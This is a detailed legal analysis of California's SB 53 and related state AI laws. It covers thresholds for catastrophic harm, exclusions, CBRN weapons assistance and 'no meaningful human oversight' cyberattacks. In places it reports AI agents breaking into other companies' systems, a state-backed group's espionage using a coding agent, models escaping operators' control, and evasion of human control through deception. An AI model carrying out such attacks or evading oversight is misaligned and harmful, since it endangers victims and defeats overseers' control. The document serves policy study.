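Anthropic supported SB 53 on the ground that it "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The stronger claim, that the companies wrote the legal definition of catastrophe and the legislatures adopted it, would be true only if the companies' lists came first, legislators drew on them, and legislators adopted the dangers they listed as well as their procedures.

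The companies' lists came before the enacted state laws, all of which date from 2025 or later. The executive order came after Anthropic's policy but before those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although OpenAI had outlined nearly the same categories in autumn 2023. The companies' White House commitments of July 2023 were earlier still and already covered much the same dangers. The companies and the White House both helped shape those commitments.

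There is good evidence that legislators drew on company practice. California's findings describe published frameworks as "an industry best practice" that major developers had already established, and New York's findings use the same phrase. As of March 2024, SB 1047 would have required some developers to follow industry best practices, among other guidance. In a California State Senate press release, Jessica Newman of UC Berkeley, speaking in a personal capacity, said SB 53 builds on companies' voluntary commitments.

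The clearest case is the rule on thresholds. The 8 July version of the bill required companies to describe their testing procedures but did not mention capability thresholds. The Assembly committee then cited Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini, which reported how close each model was to a company threshold. The committee called such thresholds "ubiquitous" and proposed the amendment that added them to the bill. The enacted law follows the companies' own method by requiring them to set thresholds, test against them, and apply mitigations according to the results.

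The evidence that legislators also took the list of dangers from developers' frameworks is much weaker. In SB 53's findings, the legislature praised frameworks as a practice but did not discuss the categories in them. The committee named SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the working group's report as the inspirations for SB 53's scope. SB 1047's findings do not mention company policies, although Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before Wiener introduced the bill. They refer to "weapons of mass destruction, such as biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons" and to weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities. This is the language of national security, and governments were planning for CBRN attacks long before language models existed.

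Unusual features are better evidence of where the laws' categories came from than common ones like bioweapons and hacking, which anyone worried about AI disasters might think of. By September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had a threshold for automated AI research. A legislature copying their lists would probably have included it, but no state law does, and no state adopted OpenAI's persuasion category. The state laws also cover conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, and the companies' lists contain nothing like this. That wording appears in SB 1047, then the first RAISE Act, then SB 53. SB 53 is therefore most closely related to SB 1047, which had the same author and two of the same sponsoring groups, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

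The executive order and the company policies seem to share an earlier source, the July 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. The order's three examples follow the paper's sequence of dangerous capabilities, with disinformation left out. The last example has almost the same wording as the paper's phrase about evading human control through "deception and obfuscation". Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote the paper with academics and policy researchers, so the legal categories are not independent of the industry.

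The states appear to have copied the procedure from the companies, and New York and Illinois appear to have copied the list from California. California's list seems to descend mainly from SB 1047 and from ideas that the companies shared and partly wrote. Evasion of control is the hardest item to trace. It was in the executive order, it resembles the loss-of-control half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's autonomy categories, and advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53 had long worried about it. SB 1047's list omitted it, but the July 2025 draft of SB 53 included it. The published analyses don't explain who added it, and only the drafters' correspondence could settle whether the idea came from a company, the order or the sponsors.

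## How much harm counts, and what is excluded

Besides the listed conduct, the definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's copy of SB 53 requires that a single incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or losses.

Summaries sometimes get the definition slightly wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a policy think tank, gives the thresholds as 50 or more people and at least $1 billion, so an incident that kills exactly 50 people would count, which it doesn't under the act. The explainer also lists the scale of harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, but the act requires both the scale and one kind of conduct. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a law firm alert, states the definition correctly.

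Casualties and property damage have separate thresholds, so an incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither. Deaths and serious injuries presumably count toward the same threshold, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet it.

### How the figures changed

The companies had much larger disasters in mind than the legislatures did.

| Text | People | Money | One incident? |
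|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Not required |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Severe harm to or death of "many" | Hundreds of billions | Not required |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Not required |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Not required |
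| SB 53 draft, 8 July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted; New York and Illinois, 2026 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Required |

OpenAI's dollar threshold is at least 200 times the state laws'. The 2017 NotPetya worm did more than $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, over ten times the state threshold but far below OpenAI's. A company therefore can't assume that the capability thresholds in its voluntary policy will satisfy SB 53. The difference may matter little for biological weapons, since a model that could help someone kill thousands of people could also help someone kill 51. It matters more for theft and cyberattacks, where a model could cause $2 billion of damage long before it could cause $200 billion.

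There is little public explanation for the particular numbers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". That is a reason for a high threshold, but not for choosing 100 people over 50 or 500. The same document contains the amendment that cut the figure from 100 to 50. The committee gave no reason for this change, though it explained other amendments at length, including the new revenue threshold for developers. It said the July amendments as a whole would strengthen the bill, and a lower casualty figure fits that aim. The figure stayed at 50 through the September amendments, which mostly weakened the bill. New York's figure fell from 100 to 50 when its legislature copied California's definition.

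### How likely, and how much the model must contribute

SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". In injury law, a foreseeable harm is roughly one that a careful person in the same position would anticipate. A material risk is one large enough to matter, but the act doesn't set a probability threshold.

Suppose a company's testers estimate a one-in-1,000 chance each year that someone will use its model to kill 10,000 people with a pathogen. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, but the definition depends on whether the risk of a toll above 50 is material. Most people would probably say that a one-in-1,000 risk is material and that a one-in-a-billion risk isn't. The act leaves risks between those two to judgment.

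The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected to this kind of vagueness in a letter excerpted in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September draft. It argued that the definition lacked objective thresholds and left too much to the interpretation of whistleblowers and regulators. The complaint is fair about probability but not about scale, for which the definition gives definite numbers. The vagueness also burdens developers less than the group implied, because each company sets its own thresholds and the act tolerates reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

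SB 53's "materially contribute" is a fairly low standard of causation. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered only devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have happened otherwise. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's first RAISE Act required the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the harm to be a "probable consequence" of them. If a terrorist cell with money, a laboratory and a trained chemist uses a model to solve one difficult step in making a nerve agent, the model has probably contributed materially under SB 53, even if the chemist would have solved the step alone a month later. The same case might not count under Anthropic's wording.

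California could adopt the lower standard because it has fewer consequences under SB 53. Latham & Watkins point out that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take steps against misuse. In SB 53, contribution mainly determines which risks a company must assess and disclose.

The exclusion for models combined with other software also depends on whether the model materially contributed to the harm. If a criminal group's ransomware uses a frontier model only to translate its ransom notes into Portuguese, the exclusion applies, because the ransomware would do the same damage without the model. The exclusion would not apply if the model chose the targets and rewrote the attack code for each one. The clause adds little to the main test, which already requires a material contribution, but it reassures developers whose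 models run inside thousands of other companies' products. SB 1047 had a similar clause.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted more than this. Their letter, quoted in the September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), asked for a clear statement that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model. The enacted law has no such statement, and it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify. A company that publishes its model's weights must therefore consider what people could do with an altered copy. New York accommodated developers slightly more. The text from the New York State Senate lets a large developer argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for an alleged harm.

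### Ten attacks, or one

Suppose ten unconnected groups use the same model's expert guidance to make a nerve agent, and each group kills 20 people. The attacks kill 200 people in total, and the model's conduct is on the act's list each time. But no single incident kills more than 50 people, and the act has no provision for adding incidents together. The model's release can't count as one incident linking the attacks, because the incident has to involve the model doing something on the list, and it is the developer who releases the model.

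A model that has helped ten groups kill 20 people each could plausibly help an eleventh kill 60, so the developer would probably still have a catastrophic risk to manage. It is less clear that the developer would have to report the attacks. A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and it could argue that a risk of more than 50 deaths does not materialize in an attack that kills 20. If that argument succeeded, the state might receive no report of any of the ten attacks.

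Fraud is harder to classify. If an unsupervised model tricked 600,000 people into sending it $2,000 each, the loss would total $1.2 billion, and SB 53's list of covered conduct includes theft by false pretense. But the harm would count only if the thefts were a single incident, and SB 53 doesn't define "incident".

There is a reasonable case for counting a fraud with many victims as one incident. One model carried out one plan, and the act instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Frauds also tend to take modest sums from many people, so the reference to false pretense would rarely apply if each victim were counted separately. According to CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, Senator Wiener's concerns included "cyber crimes that affect a huge number of people and create huge damages".

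The drafting history supports a narrower reading. The July text covered harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would fairly clearly have included this fraud. By 5 September only "incident" remained. Courts often infer from such a deletion that the legislature did not want the law to cover what the deleted words described. The Assembly committee did not mention these words when it listed the September changes. Reading "incident" narrowly wouldn't make the theft item useless, since single thefts of this size do occur. In February 2025, for example, hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

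Much would probably depend on timing. A court could easily treat a fraud that ran over one weekend, from one instruction and with one script, as a single incident. It would be much harder to treat an operation that lasted 18 months and changed its story every few weeks as one incident. If the court split the fraud into two incidents with 300,000 victims each, each would cost $600 million and neither would qualify.

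### Injuries to the mind

SB 53 does not define "serious injury", the phrase it uses in its definition of catastrophic risk. Its incident reporting rules refer to "serious physical injury" and "bodily injury". Because the drafters specified "physical" and "bodily" there, "serious injury" might include severe psychological injury. But the phrase appears beside "death", so a court might read it to mean bodily harm of comparable gravity. No court has settled the question.

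Most psychological harm from chatbots would be excluded even if it counted as serious injury. If a chatbot's flattery and encouragement pushed 5,000 users into severe delusions over eight months, each injury would arise from that user's own conversations, so there would probably be 5,000 incidents with one victim each. Encouraging a delusion is also not on the list of covered conduct.

At the September hearing, Wiener raised the related case of models that had tried to get children to kill themselves. He called it catastrophic for the family and said it "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". It almost certainly falls outside the final text, because each death is a separate incident and California treats encouraging a suicide as a crime distinct from murder. Another state law, SB 243, deals with chatbots and self-harm.

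### Property, and the exclusion for share prices

SB 53 counts both tangible and intangible property, so money in a bank account should qualify along with buildings and machines. It is less clear that lost sales count, because a sale that never took place may not be "damage to, or loss of, property". If an unsupervised model shut down a regional power grid for two days, companies might lose $3 billion in sales while the equipment suffered only $50 million in damage. The uncertainty is awkward because Wiener gave the shutdown of the electric grid as an example of what worried him. The July draft referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have been a little broader.

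Under the act, a fall in the value of equity, meaning ownership shares in a company, does not count as damage to or loss of property. New York has the same clause. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value within minutes and then recovered. If an unsupervised frontier model did the same today and only share value was lost, its conduct would be a cyberattack and the loss would be more than 100 times the threshold, but the act would not classify the risk as catastrophic.

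The Assembly committee described the clause excluding lost share value as a clarification and listed it among the exemptions that responded to opponents' concerns. It gave no further reason, but there are two good ones. A company worth $2 trillion loses $1 billion in market value when its shares fall by 0.05%, so without the clause a minor attack on any very large company could pass the threshold. Counting lost share value could also count the same damage twice. If a cyberattack destroys a factory, the owner's shares fall partly because the factory is gone.

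The clause excludes only losses in the value of equity, so other financial harm can still count. If the crash brought down a bank and its depositors lost $1.2 billion, those deposits would count. If a model stole $2 billion of shares from people's brokerage accounts, that would probably count too, since the owners would have lost the shares themselves and not just some of their value. It is less clear whether a fall in bond prices would count, because bonds are debt rather than equity.

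### Lawful activity of the federal government

The exclusion for risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" also entered the bill after the July hearing. The Assembly committee again cited opponents' concerns without saying who had asked for the exclusion. The reason is probably constitutional, since states have very little power to regulate federal operations. The exclusion also keeps a state law from treating ordinary work at a federal weapons laboratory as a potential catastrophe. If the laboratory used a frontier model to help design a nuclear warhead, the model would be giving expert-level assistance in creating a nuclear weapon, which is the first item on the list.

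The exclusion would also clearly cover a military cyber operation in which the armed forces lawfully used an unsupervised model to disable an enemy's power stations. It matters less for air strikes, because a lawful killing in war isn't murder and so wouldn't be on the list anyway. Many autonomous weapons also run on narrow, purpose-built systems, which are not frontier models.

Surveillance would mostly fall outside the definition even without the exclusion. A federal agency that used a model to read the private messages of millions of people might greatly harm their privacy, but it would not kill anyone or destroy property. The exclusion would matter only if the surveillance also did physical or financial damage, for instance if a model hacking into phone networks without supervision caused an outage that killed more than 50 people.

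The exclusion covers only lawful activity by the federal government, so state police and foreign armies are not exempt. A developer may know too little about a secret operation to judge whether it is legal. A capability is not exempt just because the federal government uses it. If a criminal could do the same damage with the army's cyber model, the developer still has to assess that risk.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. Suppose a model escapes its operators' control during a lawful military exercise and kills a soldier. The developer would normally have to report a death from loss of control. But if a classified contract forbade the developer to tell a state agency, the contract would prevail.

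## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The first item on SB 53's list is help with a CBRN weapon. The other frontier AI laws and the major developers' policies also cover this danger, but they use different tests for a model's contribution. Developers usually measure uplift over what a person could do without the model. The test in the state laws is the quality of the help, and the test in the EU Code is whether the model makes an attack or accident easier to cause or more harmful.

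### Three definitions

A system card is the report that a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 applies two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can stand in for the specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two similar levels, one for novices making known weapons and one for experts making new ones. Under this framework, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

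SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts refer to "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers risks from "enabling" CBRN attacks or accidents.

| | Anthropic, known weapons | Anthropic, novel weapons | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological | All four kinds | All four kinds, and related materials |
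| Who gets the help | People with basic technical training | A well-resourced team | Anyone | Mainly malicious actors |
| How much help | Significant | Replaces world-leading specialists | Expert-level | Significantly lowers barriers or raises impact |
| Activities | Making or obtaining, and deploying | The whole path from design to deployment | Creation or release | Design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, use |
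| Accidents | No | No | No | Yes |

Uplift depends on what the user could already do, while "expert-level" describes the help itself. If a virology professor asks a model a question she could have answered herself, the reply may be expert-level but provide no uplift. A student who can't follow a basic protocol may get enormous uplift from a clear explanation of first-year material, none of which is expert-level. SB 53 addresses the professor's case through a separate requirement that the model contribute materially to the harm, but it has no similar provision for the student's case.

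### A competent novice

A model could coach a biology graduate for six months, giving answers about as good as a decent laboratory technician's. She would not become an expert, but she would learn to make a poor version of a known weapon. Anthropic's lower threshold covers this case if the weapon could do catastrophic damage, and the EU Code covers it because the model has lowered a barrier to making the weapon.

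The state laws are less clear. They don't require the user to become an expert, because "expert-level assistance" describes the help and not the person who receives it. But a developer could argue that technician-level answers are not expert-level, however many of them she gets. The opposing argument is that the coaching as a whole did an expert's job, because she would otherwise have needed an expert at her side for six months. The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, and SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally. The first is closer to how Anthropic's testers use the words. On their scale from 0 to 4, help comparable to that of a junior specialist scores 1, and "expert-level" guidance scores 3.

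### Materials, targets and accidents

Creating a weapon probably includes getting its ingredients, but it does not include getting a finished weapon. If a model helped a group plan the theft of chemical shells from an army depot, it would be assisting in acquisition, which the EU Code mentions but the state laws don't. The state laws would apply only if the model also helped the group release the contents.

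Help with choosing a target might count as help with release. Advice on where and when a release would kill the most people requires expertise and bears directly on the release, but picking out a rally that a terrorist would like to attack requires no expertise, so that help would hardly be expert-level. This matters because the experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it very strong at scenario selection, logistics and operational tradecraft, the activities that the state definition covers least clearly.

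The EU Code and US state laws treat an accident in a lawful laboratory differently. Suppose a university with the right permits uses a model to plan vaccine research on a dangerous strain of influenza. The model's advice on containment is wrong, the virus escapes and 300 people die. The EU Code covers this because it refers to accidents as well as attacks, and to materials as well as weapons. The state laws almost certainly don't, because nobody was making a weapon. SB 53 doesn't define "weapon", but the Biological Weapons Convention distinguishes weapons by purpose and allows the same organisms for peaceful research. Biosafety rules would still apply to the laboratory, but SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to assess how its model might contribute to such an accident.

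### Bombs and drones

The 1995 Oklahoma City truck bomb killed 168 people, more than three times the state threshold. A model that guided someone through building a similar bomb would not meet the state definition, because ordinary explosives are not CBRN weapons. Federal criminal law uses a broader category, "weapon of mass destruction," which includes bombs. Prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using one.

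Armed drones are also missing from the state list. Nothing on it would apply if an extremist used a model's advice to build 200 of them and flew them into a stadium himself. If a model chose the victims and flew the drones without meaningful supervision, the attack would count as unsupervised murder but not as help with a weapon.

The EU Code requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond its four specified ones, which don't include conventional weapons. Its list of possible sources of such risks includes capabilities for acquiring or proliferating "other such" weapons. A signatory could therefore have to assess the risk of its model helping with drone attacks, if it judged the danger large enough and specific to the most capable models.

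The best defense of the American line is that a chatbot may add little marginal risk for bombs, because instructions for making them have circulated for decades. This argument is weaker for drones, because making 200 of them fly together is a hard software problem, and writing software is one of the things frontier models do best.

### Information that is already public

SB 53's exclusion for "otherwise publicly accessible" information applies only if the information is available in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. If a model repeats an encyclopedia's description of a nerve agent, the developer doesn't have to treat the answer as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion gives a legal rationale for developers' practice of measuring uplift by comparing models with search engines.

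A user might ask for a full plan, and the model might build one from 40 journal articles, a patent and a retired chemist's memoir. Every fact in the plan is public, but no public document contains the plan, and an untrained person would not know which articles to read or which of them are wrong. The better reading is that an assembled plan falls outside the exclusion unless someone has already published something like it. A developer could argue that "information" means the individual facts, in which case the exclusion would apply. But models learn mostly from public text, so that reading would exclude most of the help that the first item on the list is supposed to cover. It would also give the words "substantially similar form" little effect.

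*CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model could combine knowledge from different fields and save even experts substantial time.

The argument that coaching falls outside the exclusion is even stronger. When a model works out why a user's experiment failed, its diagnosis isn't in a textbook, though the general principle may be. A model that places orders with suppliers on a user's behalf is taking an action rather than giving out information.

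The vetoed SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources. SB 53 does not refer to an ordinary person, so a rare monograph in a single university library might count as publicly accessible, although few people would ever find it. However, SB 53 requires the publicly accessible information to be in a similar form, which SB 1047 did not.

Under SB 53, a rival's model doesn't count as a public source. Otherwise, the first company to release a model that gave dangerous advice freely would have lowered the standard for all the others. The law doesn't address whether a model's answer becomes public once someone posts it on a website, which is arguably a source other than a foundation model.

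### A randomized trial with novices

The exclusion assumes that public information already gives a would-be attacker some help, and that only help beyond this matters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured roughly that additional help. The study followed 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, working with a virus that is not known to cause disease.

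The study randomly assigned participants to two groups. One had the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (automated filters for dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models, but neither group received instruction in the tasks themselves.

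Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), the study's main measure, against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). That one-person difference is not evidence that the models hurt performance. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. People with models got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

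When the researchers pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed with a model. But the plausible range for that factor is 0.74 to 2.62, so the number who succeed with a model could be between 7 and 26.

The trial offers only limited reassurance about the models of mid-2025, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the results don't show whether a model helps people acquire either. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case,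 because newer models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

The trial also doesn't show whether the help was expert-level, because no group had a human expert to consult. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and novices may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models' help seems weaker than a good supervisor's, even though the same models had beaten experts on written tests.

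### What developers found in 2025 and 2026

Developers' own risk assessments have mostly been precautionary. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help novices, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent that July, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

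By late 2026 this had become routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as able to help with known weapons but not with novel ones. According to Anthropic's public summary (2026), Opus 5.5 struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made errors that users without the right expertise missed. Anthropic also treats Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, as past the lower threshold, so that threshold no longer separates the company's most capable new models from its weakest.

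The evidence behind these judgments is mixed. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology, on which human experts averaged 0.22. In hands-on exercises, the biology experts rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes the lower threshold.

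The higher threshold depends even more on judgment. A review by MCNAIR, posted on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on exercises with human participants. In one, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', which suggests the model made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise, at least in defensive work.

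The threshold has also moved. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the earlier wording covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording covers only models that can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet judged it below the threshold. That judgment would have been much harder to defend under the earlier wording. Calling the change a clarification also matters legally, because Anthropic uses the same threshold in its SB 53 compliance framework, and the act requires a published justification only for material changes.

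### Which findings would meet the statutory words

A confirmed finding that a model had crossed Anthropic's lower threshold would probably meet the state definition, because helping a science graduate build a working weapon would require the model to do work that normally takes an expert. A finding on novel weapons would easily meet the definition, since the laws require neither novelty nor world-leading skill. A company that set a threshold only for novel weapons would leave much of the statutory category untested.

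The trial's result may be worrying, but it would not meet the definition by itself, because a factor of 1.4 on laboratory tasks doesn't show expert-level help with a weapon. The virology score is better evidence of expert-level answers, but answering exam questions is not the same as helping someone make a weapon.

A company can treat a model as though it had crossed a threshold without finding that it has. In practice, this distinction matters little to a cautious company, because the thresholds in SB 53 concern capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, but it matters more to a company that waits for proof. Because proof is hard to get, such a company could keep concluding for a long time that its model provides no expert-level assistance, and the act includes no test that the state could use to contradict it.

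### Why nuclear and radiological weapons are on the list

Anthropic's current thresholds leave out nuclear and radiological weapons. Its 2025 system card still had a section on all four kinds of weapon, but the threat models concentrated on biology. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a research category the same year. Google's framework includes both nuclear and radiological weapons.

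Nuclear weapons get less weight mainly because most people are kept from building one by a lack of material rather than of knowledge. They would need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to make and which governments guard closely. A model that explains the physics well adds little for someone who can't get either. Knowledge and skill are a larger part of the difficulty with biological weapons. Nuclear risks are also hard for a company to test because much of the relevant information is classified, so Anthropic has had to work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to do it.

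Legislators took over a phrase that governments had long used, and they could add a weapon to a statutory list without a test or a threat model. A developer can still conclude that nuclear risk from its model is not foreseeable and material, and discuss it only briefly. If a future model changed that, for example by making enrichment much easier, the law would already cover it.

Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, would probably kill few people through radiation, but contaminating the center of a large city could easily cost more than $1 billion in cleanup and lost buildings. They are the only CBRN weapons for which the property threshold is likely to matter more than the number of casualties.

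## Cyberattacks, with and without a human in charge

A model that guides someone through making a chemical weapon falls under the first item on SB 53's list of conduct, even if that person makes every decision. The cyberattack item applies only when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so it doesn't cover a model that guides a hacker through shutting down a power grid, however expert the help. The New York and Illinois acts have the same condition. The EU Code and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework don't, and neither did SB 1047.

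| Text | What the model does | Does the text cover an attack that a person directs? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by lowering barriers for malicious actors | Yes |
| OpenAI, High threshold | Removes obstacles to large-scale operations, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical threshold | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Yes, if the model has this ability |
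| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Attacks critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions for doing so | Yes |
| SB 53, New York, Illinois | Carries out any cyberattack | Only if the person's involvement isn't meaningful |

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold for cyber capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, objected that this threshold depends on "automating" attacks, although models might greatly strengthen human hackers before they could automate anything. OpenAI has since explained the threshold more broadly, to include models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems.

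California's legislature has covered human-directed attacks before. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks only on networks and facilities whose loss would seriously damage security, the economy or public health. It also required the model to have given "precise instructions" for a human-directed attack, and a court might have had to decide whether malicious code that a hacker runs qualifies. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had neither limit and counted any assistance.

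There is a reasonable argument for the September amendment that removed assistance. Finding a flaw in a network takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, so "assist" could have covered almost any good coding model. But the definition already required a material contribution to a very large harm, which would have excluded most ordinary coding help. The drafters could also have narrowed the term by reusing "expert-level assistance" from the weapons item.

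The act still covers attacks by human hackers on the developer. A frontier AI framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights, and a theft of weights that injures someone is reportable even if people directed every part of it. The whistleblower provisions define that incident slightly more broadly, to include damage to property.

### The meaning of "no meaningful human oversight"

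AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines common words such as "property" and "deploy", but not "cyberattack" or "meaningful human oversight". Courts would start from the ordinary meaning of those two terms.

"Cyberattack" probably includes espionage, since the definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, covers the theft of controlled information. A security test that the system's owner has agreed to presumably isn't an attack. The act also lists four crimes, for which it requires that the conduct would be criminal if a human did it. That requirement doesn't apply to cyberattacks, so a model might carry one out without anything like criminal intent. This matters for the 2026 cases in which developers' own agents broke into other companies' systems.

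The word "human" has no qualifier either, so an attacker who closely supervises the model takes the attack outside the definition, just as a security officer supervising it would. The three nouns follow "no" and are joined by "or", so all three kinds of involvement have to be absent. On a strict reading, one meaningful intervention in a long operation would exclude it.

Because the enacted wording says "meaningful," token human involvement doesn't take a crime outside the definition. SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53 covered crimes that a model committed with "limited" human involvement, which would have included an operation in which a person made two real decisions in a month. The enacted wording probably doesn't include that operation, because the decisions, though few, are meaningful.

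Journalists and advocates often shorten the clause to "autonomous" attacks, as AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* does. This is close, but it suggests that the test is what the model can do alone, when the statutory test is what people actually did. A highly autonomous model falls outside the clause if a criminal is watching it attentively.

The act gives courts some reason to read the exclusion narrowly. It requires liberal construction, and its findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers, a phrase that fits people using AI tools better than a model acting alone. The legislature's deletion of "assist" is stronger evidence for a broad reading. A court could hold that careless supervision isn't meaningful, but it could hardly read the act to cover help to human hackers after the legislature had removed that word.

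### Three attackers

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. People chose the targets, but Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion, for example to approve breaking into a target after examining it or to decide what data to take.

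Those decisions probably count as meaningful supervision. A manager who chooses the projects and approves each stage supervises the staff, even if they do 90% of the work. If the people had only watched, a court might accept that nobody supervises a model that acts much faster than a person can follow, but they made the decisions that mattered most to the victims. So the campaign probably falls outside the state list, even though a model did most of the hacking, and nothing Anthropic reported came near the $1 billion threshold. The EU Code's category covers the same kind of help regardless of who makes the decisions.

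A criminal might instead tell an agent to extort money from as many hospitals as it can, then not check on it for two weeks. He chose the goal and the kind of victim, as GTG-1002's operators did, but he didn't supervise what followed. The state definition should cover this, because a person starts almost every model, and the clause would apply to hardly anything if giving the first instruction counted as oversight. The case is harder if he reads a short summary every evening and changes nothing. He knows what the agent is doing and could stop it, which is minimal oversight, and a court could reasonably rule either way.

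A harder case is a teenager whose agent asks permission before each step of an attack on a payment company. He presses "yes" 400 times without understanding any of the requests, so on paper a person has approved everything. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, adopted in 2025, count human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyzes it and has the authority to change the decision. Those rules don't govern SB 53, but they are a sensible model for interpreting "meaningful", and the teenager's approvals would not meet them. He did know he was attacking a payment company, and he could have ended the attack with a single "no". But the attack probably still counts under SB 53, because he used no judgment in approving the steps.

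A developer may be unable to tell whether a person was supervising an attack. If the model runs on the company's servers, the logs show when a user sends a message but not whether they read the replies. If the company has published the weights, there may be no logs. A developer that has to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it could need much longer to determine whether anyone was supervising the attack.

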